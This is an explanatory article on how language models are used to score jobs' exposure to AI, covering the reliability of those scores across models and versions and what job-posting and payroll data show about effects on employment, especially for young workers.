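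Henseke and colleagues found more agreement between models, at least in their ranking of jobs. They had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own jobs. The correlation between two models' rankings of jobs ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. But the scores themselves differed widely, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

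Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found still closer agreement between models on a different question. They used language models to rate how feasible it would be to train AI to do each of 17,951 O*NET tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and is rewarded for success. Tasks that need a human body score zero. The others get eight ratings, for example on how easily someone could check the result or simulate the setting. Occupation scores from their main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, correlated at 0.971 with those from GPT-5.6 Luna and at 0.965 with those from GLM-5.3.

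Yin has said that the rankings in her study "barely correlate with each other", so the three studies do conflict. Some of the difference probably comes from their methods. Yin and colleagues had each model choose one label per task, so a slight difference in judgement could change the label completely. Henseke and colleagues let the models spread probabilities over the labels, which keeps slight differences small. In the reinforcement-learning index, 43.9% of tasks score zero because they are physical, and the models agreed on that step for about 94% of tasks. Much of the 0.97 correlation may therefore reflect agreement about which jobs are physical. Averaging also raises the correlation, since the correlations for single tasks were lower, between 0.87 and 0.90.

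Hiring Lab's index also relies heavily on physical presence, so its broad rankings would probably hold with a different model. San Jose would very likely still rank above Gettysburg. The headline figures, 41% of skills and 26% of postings, are less certain to hold because they are shares above a cutoff, and such shares varied most between Henseke's raters.

Using two models instead of one helps, but not by much. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single rater's ranking at 0.75 and that of the average of all nine raters at 0.96. The standard formula for averaging raters reproduces that increase, and it gives about 0.86 for two raters.

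Hiring Lab doesn't average its two raters, though. It pools their 30 scores and takes the most frequent. If GPT-4.1 gives fifteen 4s for problem-solving and Claude gives fifteen 3s, the scores tie and the skill gets a 3. If one of Claude's runs gives a 2 instead, 4 becomes the most frequent score, by fifteen to fourteen. A lower rating in one run has then raised the final score, which moves a desk skill from assisted to hybrid. When the two models disagree, the rule favours the one with more consistent scores, whether or not they are right.

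Hiring Lab also dropped models that it found unstable or overconfident. Repeated runs can reveal instability, but detecting overconfidence requires comparing the ratings with performance, and Hiring Lab describes no such comparison. Barkan and colleagues made one and found that GPT-4.1, which Hiring Lab kept, was overconfident like the other models they tested. Dropping models for giving high ratings also makes the remaining ones look more consistent than models in general are.

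Henseke and colleagues set out what more runs and more raters can fix. They write the score that rater $r$ gives to a work activity in a particular occupation, $c$, as

$$G_c(r)=G_c^{*}+b_c+\delta_c(r)+u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c^{*}$ is the true exposure, $b_c$ is an error that all raters share, $\delta_c(r)$ is an error typical of one company's models or one version, and $u_c(r)$ is the remaining error specific to that rating, including chance. Repeating the prompt reduces the part of $u_c(r)$ due to chance, and adding different models reduces $\delta_c(r)$. Neither reduces $b_c$, which could arise if all the models had learned from the same articles exaggerating what AI can do.

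### Did AI improve, or did the rater change?

Hiring Lab attributes the higher scores of 2025 to "genuine gains" in what AI can do. Its check of the skill definitions supports this, since only one skill, HTML, had both a changed definition and a large change in its rating. But the models doing the rating had also changed. Henseke and colleagues found that switching between versions of one company's models altered the ratings as much as switching between companies. Yin and colleagues warn that using an old rubric with a new model produces scores that differ systematically from the old ones.

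The share of hybrid and full skills rose from under 4% to 41% on the same grid. That rise is about as large as the gap between the raters that gave the lowest and highest scores in Henseke's study, all of which had the same prompt. A change of rater alone could therefore produce it. Models also improved that year, so some of the rise is surely real. Having the 2025 raters score what AI could do in 2024 would help estimate how much. If they also put 41% of skills in the top two categories for 2024, the change of raters would explain the rise. Testing both generations of models on the same samples of real work would be a better test but a more expensive one.

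The metro scores of August 2026 have nearly the opposite problem, because they rest on ratings that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made in spring 2025. Those models could not account for systems that did not exist yet. For their 2026 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the Eloundou labels around AI agents that can use a browser and other workplace software, because tasks that once needed specially built software may no longer need it. A rating that was too generous in 2025 could therefore be too low now. Indeed Hiring Lab describes the index as a baseline, not an upper limit.

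The reinforcement-learning index rates what AI could learn to do, which is meant to make it go out of date more slowly. Power plant operators score high on it and low on general exposure measures because their work involves little text but has results that a computer can check. The index still depends on language models' judgement, in this case about training methods.

### Checking the ratings against something else

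Hiring Lab's analysts review the ratings for plausibility. This catches absurd scores, such as a high one for cooking, but misses ordinary mistakes that look plausible. The ILO's experts went further and changed individual scores. Hiring Lab could ask nurses, medical coders and programmers to rate a random sample of skills without seeing the models' answers, or have them grade AI's attempts at real work. A few hundred skills would be enough to estimate how often the models are wrong and whether they tend to rate skills too high or too low.

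Mouchel and colleagues still use a language model, but they give it evidence. They collected more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts, and a search system picked out the relevant ones for each of 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. The model also received O*NET's survey data on working conditions, such as how much the job depends on face-to-face contact. For medical coding, it might receive a report on a hospital that had tried coding software and a study of the errors.

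The evidence made the labels much steadier. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 1.6% of them, compared with more than 20% without the evidence. Where the two methods disagreed, human annotators and automated judges chose the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. The evidence also raised the correlation between occupation scores and actual use of Claude by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model.

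The gain in stability is impressive, but stable labels can be wrong here too if the news coverage is too optimistic. A label may also do better on the preference test because the argument behind it is better documented. Closer agreement with usage only modestly supports a measure of what AI *could* do, since that should exceed what people do with it so far.

Records of chatbot use don't depend on predictions. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that 68% of Claude use fell on tasks rated fully feasible for a language model in the Eloundou scores, and 3% on tasks rated not feasible. This is some evidence that the scores identify work for which people find AI useful. Anthropic's own measure combines the usage records with the Eloundou scores. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a task scores higher if AI could in theory do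 most of it, it appears in the usage data, and people mostly use AI to automate it.

The trouble is that the people who use a chatbot are not a cross-section of workers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through business accounts, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut measure the imbalance by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment:

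$$\psi_{o,p}=\frac{f_p(o)}{f(o)}$$

where $f_p(o)$ is occupation $o$'s share of conversations on platform $p$ and $f(o)$ is its share of employment. For computer occupations on consumer Claude this is 32 / 3.4, or about 9.4. For food preparation it is about 0.08.

They then rebuilt Anthropic's measure with data from different platforms and dates, keeping everything else the same. The estimated relationship between exposure and employment changed sign when they switched from Claude's consumer data to its business data. They also divided each score by $\psi_{o,p}$ so that occupations counted according to their employment. This shrank the estimate by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole.

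That correction accounts for which occupations appear in the records, but it cannot account for which tasks appear. If nurses who use Claude mostly ask it about paperwork, the records will make nursing look like mostly paperwork. Yin and Ogut know of no representative survey that measures workers' time in enough detail to correct this.

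## Whether exposure means job loss

Even if every rating were correct, an exposure score would not show how many people employers will need. A high score leads to fewer jobs only if four things happen:

1. AI can do the work to the standard the employer needs.
2. Employers adopt it for that work.
3. They do not put the time it saves to other work.
4. Demand does not grow enough to make up the difference.

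Exposure scores estimate whether AI could do a job's tasks, but not whether firms will use it for those tasks or cut jobs if they do. The ILO points out that a firm may have no reason to automate a task if the technology is expensive and wages are low. The Dallas Fed's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith, reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier, but a firm that uses AI may not use it for every task it could do. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reports that many more firms in its region are retraining workers in exposed occupations than are cutting back on hiring.

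Suppose a company codes medical records for hospitals and employs 100 coders. Half of their hours go on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The number of coders the company then needs is

$$L_1=L_0\,\bigl(1-E\,a\,s\,(1-r)\bigr)(1+g)$$

where $L_0$ is the original number of coders, $E$ is the exposed share of their hours, $a$ is the share of exposed work for which the company uses AI, $s$ is the share of time saved, $r$ is the share of saved time that goes to other work, and $g$ is the growth in the number of records.

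| What the company does | Coders needed |
|---|---|
| Does not adopt AI | 100 |
| Uses AI for all the exposed work | 75 |
| Also puts two-fifths of the saved time into appealing rejected insurance claims | 85 |
| Also wins enough new business to code 20% more records | 102 |

The exposure score is 0.5 in every row. In the last row, the company needs more coders than it started with, assuming appeals grow in line with records.

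In the simulations in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), the same AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand responded weakly to lower prices, and by less than one point when demand responded strongly. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases.

Growth in demand can also lag behind automation. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) modelled an economy in which firms can automate existing work quickly but need time to expand or launch new products. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6% at first. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

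People in occupations with low exposure scores can also lose their jobs. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters, not because a machine took over the repairs.

### What the makers of the scores claim

Hering and Rojas say they measure only the potential for transformation, and that people may still be needed for skills in the full transformation category. The ILO tells governments not to use exposure scores to forecast job losses. It recommends treating the scores as early warnings that a job's content may change, and reading them alongside data on employment, wages and adoption.

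The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attached a similar warning to the exposure categories it published in August 2026 with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the agency combined five existing measures. Three are theoretical: AIOE, the Eloundou scores, and scores that Eisfeldt and colleagues produced by applying the Eloundou rubric with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two draw on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

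BLS converted each measure into percentile ranks, then took the median of each occupation's three theoretical ranks and the median of its two usage ranks. An occupation at the 90th, 80th and 60th percentiles on the theoretical measures and the 70th and 50th on the usage measures would have medians of 80 and 60. A clustering algorithm used the two medians to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The categories are purely relative, so each occupation would stay in the same one if every score doubled.

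BLS warns that its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages, productivity or adoption, and that they do not distinguish automating a job from assisting the person who does it. Its employment projections differ even within the top category. According to TechInformed, the 206 occupations in that category include customer service representatives and web developers, but BLS expects customer service employment to fall by 5% by 2035 and web developer employment to grow by nearly 4%. These projections show how BLS interprets its categories, but they are forecasts and do not establish what AI will do.

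### Job postings

Job postings are among the most up-to-date evidence, but they count advertisements, not people hired or employed. In mid-2026 Indeed Hiring Lab compared changes in US postings with each occupation's exposure to generative AI, presumably as measured by the GSTI. The more exposed occupations generally lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, although they also generally regained the most in the last year of that period.

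Software development postings rose by almost 15% after late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%. Some postings belong to both groups.

Indeed Hiring Lab concluded that the relationship between AI exposure and jobs "appears to be flipping, from job destruction to job creation". Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, had already told a conference that demand was growing most in the most exposed sectors, as Fortune (2026) reported in May.

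The figures do not establish either half of that conclusion. Hiring Lab describes the correlation as "uncontrolled", meaning that it did not account for other differences between occupations. The four-year comparison starts at the peak of the labour market, six months before ChatGPT came out and two months after interest rates began to rise. Technology firms may also have been returning to normal after the pandemic. Either this or higher interest rates could have reduced postings in exposed occupations even if AI had no effect.

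The one-year comparison has the opposite problem, because it starts from a low point. If postings fall from 100 to 60 and then rise to 69, they have grown by 15% from the low but are still 31% below where they started. Occupations whose postings fell furthest have the most room to recover, whatever caused the fall. Hiring Lab's figures imply that software postings were at about 63% of their pre-pandemic level in February 2025, so the rebound has reversed roughly a quarter of the decline. The four-year comparison includes the rebound as its final year, so postings had still fallen most in the more exposed occupations even after the rebound.

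The launch of Claude Code is weak evidence of a cause, since Hiring Lab did not compare employers that use such tools with similar employers that don't. Some of the jobs with AI in the title may involve building AI products, so the rise may partly reflect investment in AI rather than greater demand for programmers whom AI has made more productive. The wider market has changed too. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, total postings on Indeed had stopped falling year on year for the first time in almost four years.

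The New York Fed examined the timing more closely, using job postings that the data company Lightcast gathers from job boards and company sites, and Anthropic's usage-based exposure measure. For each quarter from 2018 to 2025, it measured the gap in postings between occupations scoring at least 0.2 and all others, relative to the gap in the quarter before ChatGPT's release. Postings in the exposed occupations began to fall relative to the others before 2022, with no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stabilised after 2023. If AI had caused the decline, the gap should have been stable until late 2022 and widened afterwards. Junior postings in exposed occupations also did not fall relative to senior ones.

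*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found similar timing in the risk of unemployment. In the most exposed occupations, this risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off in the quarters after ChatGPT's release.

Dodini and Smith used the same kind of data, Lightcast postings and an Anthropic measure based on Claude use, but reached a different conclusion. They compared occupations within the same industry so that a slump in the technology industry, for example, would not look like an effect of AI. For every extra 10 percentage points in the share of an occupation's tasks that were automatable, its postings in Texas had fallen by 5% relative to others by the end of 2023, and by about 8% by early 2025. They also followed firms that appeared in the data throughout, scoring each by the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT. The more exposed firms had cut their postings by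 8–9% by early 2026.

Ten points is a large difference on this measure. Only about 5% of a medical records technician's tasks count as automatable, although the occupation scores 0.52 out of 1 on the ILO's own index. The estimated effect on total postings in Texas is therefore small, at 2.6% in 2025.

Dodini and Smith attribute the decline to generative AI. Their design rules out industry-wide slumps as the cause, but not a slump in one occupation, such as programming, across many industries. They also measure the change from before ChatGPT's release, so a decline already under way could account for part of the 8%. The New York Fed's results suggest that there was such a decline, though AI may still have prolonged or deepened it.

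### Hiring and employment

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to count people in jobs. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 version of Eloundou's beta score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

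Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell for young workers but grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed. In the Cleveland Fed commentary *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) similarly finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find work, not because they are losing jobs faster.

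Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they have not shown AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations had done unusually well in the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17 took these workers below their pre-pandemic position, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

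Education is a bigger difficulty, because the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9 once the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI is good at what formal education teaches, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data, and the survey figure could be due to chance. ADP's clients include few very small firms, so the payroll results may not apply to the whole economy.

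The New York Fed's finding on junior postings seems to conflict with the payroll results, but a job labelled "junior" does not necessarily go to a worker under 26. Employers may be filling junior openings with more experienced applicants. Postings may also have become a less reliable sign of hiring because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, generative AI can lead employers to advertise jobs they are less intent on filling.

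The economist Gad Levanon tested two of the indexes using BLS employment figures from about 1.1 million workplaces. Levanon estimated how fast each occupation grew between 2023 and 2025, after allowing for growth in the industries that employ it, then correlated these growth rates with AIOE and the Eloundou scores across 29 groups of white-collar occupations. The correlations were +0.28 for AIOE and +0.05 for Eloundou, whereas both should be clearly negative if high exposure meant fewer jobs in the near term.

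Those weak correlations hide large changes in opposite directions. Employment of customer service representatives grew by 3.2% a year in 2015–19 but shrank by 4.2% a year in 2023–25, while annual growth among operations managers rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. Levanon calls the scores "sign-blind" because an occupation can score high whether AI replaces its workers or helps them. Levanon thinks employment shrinks in jobs that employers can reduce to a procedure with checkable results, and holds up in jobs that depend on judgement and accountability. That fits the customer service representatives and operations managers, but a better test will be Levanon's prediction that employment of claims adjusters and cost estimators, which is still growing or flat, will start to decline within two to three years.

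The test is weaker evidence against the scores than it first appears. With only 29 groups, a correlation of at least 0.28 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. The test also leaves out manual occupations, so it excludes the difference between desk work and physical work, which the scores capture best.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) used the ILO's exposure index to compare nine broad occupational groups in Europe, including manual work. It found that employment grew faster in the more exposed groups. Employment in those groups grew more slowly when a hiring-based index of AI activity was high, but a stricter statistical test could not distinguish that result from chance.

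A lack of correlation doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between exposure to language models and job creation or loss at US workplaces up to early 2026. Their model predicts this result at the pace firms have adopted AI, but the same result would appear if AI had no effect on payrolls.

### Knowing where to look

Exposure scores may still help researchers find effects, even if they don't predict the direction of those effects. In the ADP data, total employment looks healthy, and the gap appears only when the researchers sort workers by both age and exposure. It also appears with five other exposure measures, including AIOE. On those measures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10–13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed. Combining measures may help further. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which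 no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of several explained about 30% of the variation between occupations.

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* similarly argues for using the scores to decide where government support might be needed, but warns that they cannot separate AI's effect from everything else in the economy. A labour ministry could reasonably use them to choose which occupations' entry-level hiring to track every month, since a false alarm would do little harm. Advising students to avoid those occupations would also require knowing whether AI will increase or reduce employment in them.

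Usage records give some indication of whether exposure raises or lowers employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those in which they mostly use it as an assistant. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automating use. Assisting use was not associated with a significant fall, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

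An exposure score is useful, even as a guide to where to look, only if it does better than a list of desk jobs that require a degree. The graduate adjustment halves the gap, which suggests that such a list would capture part of the difference. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. The Eloundou scores therefore capture something that education alone does not.
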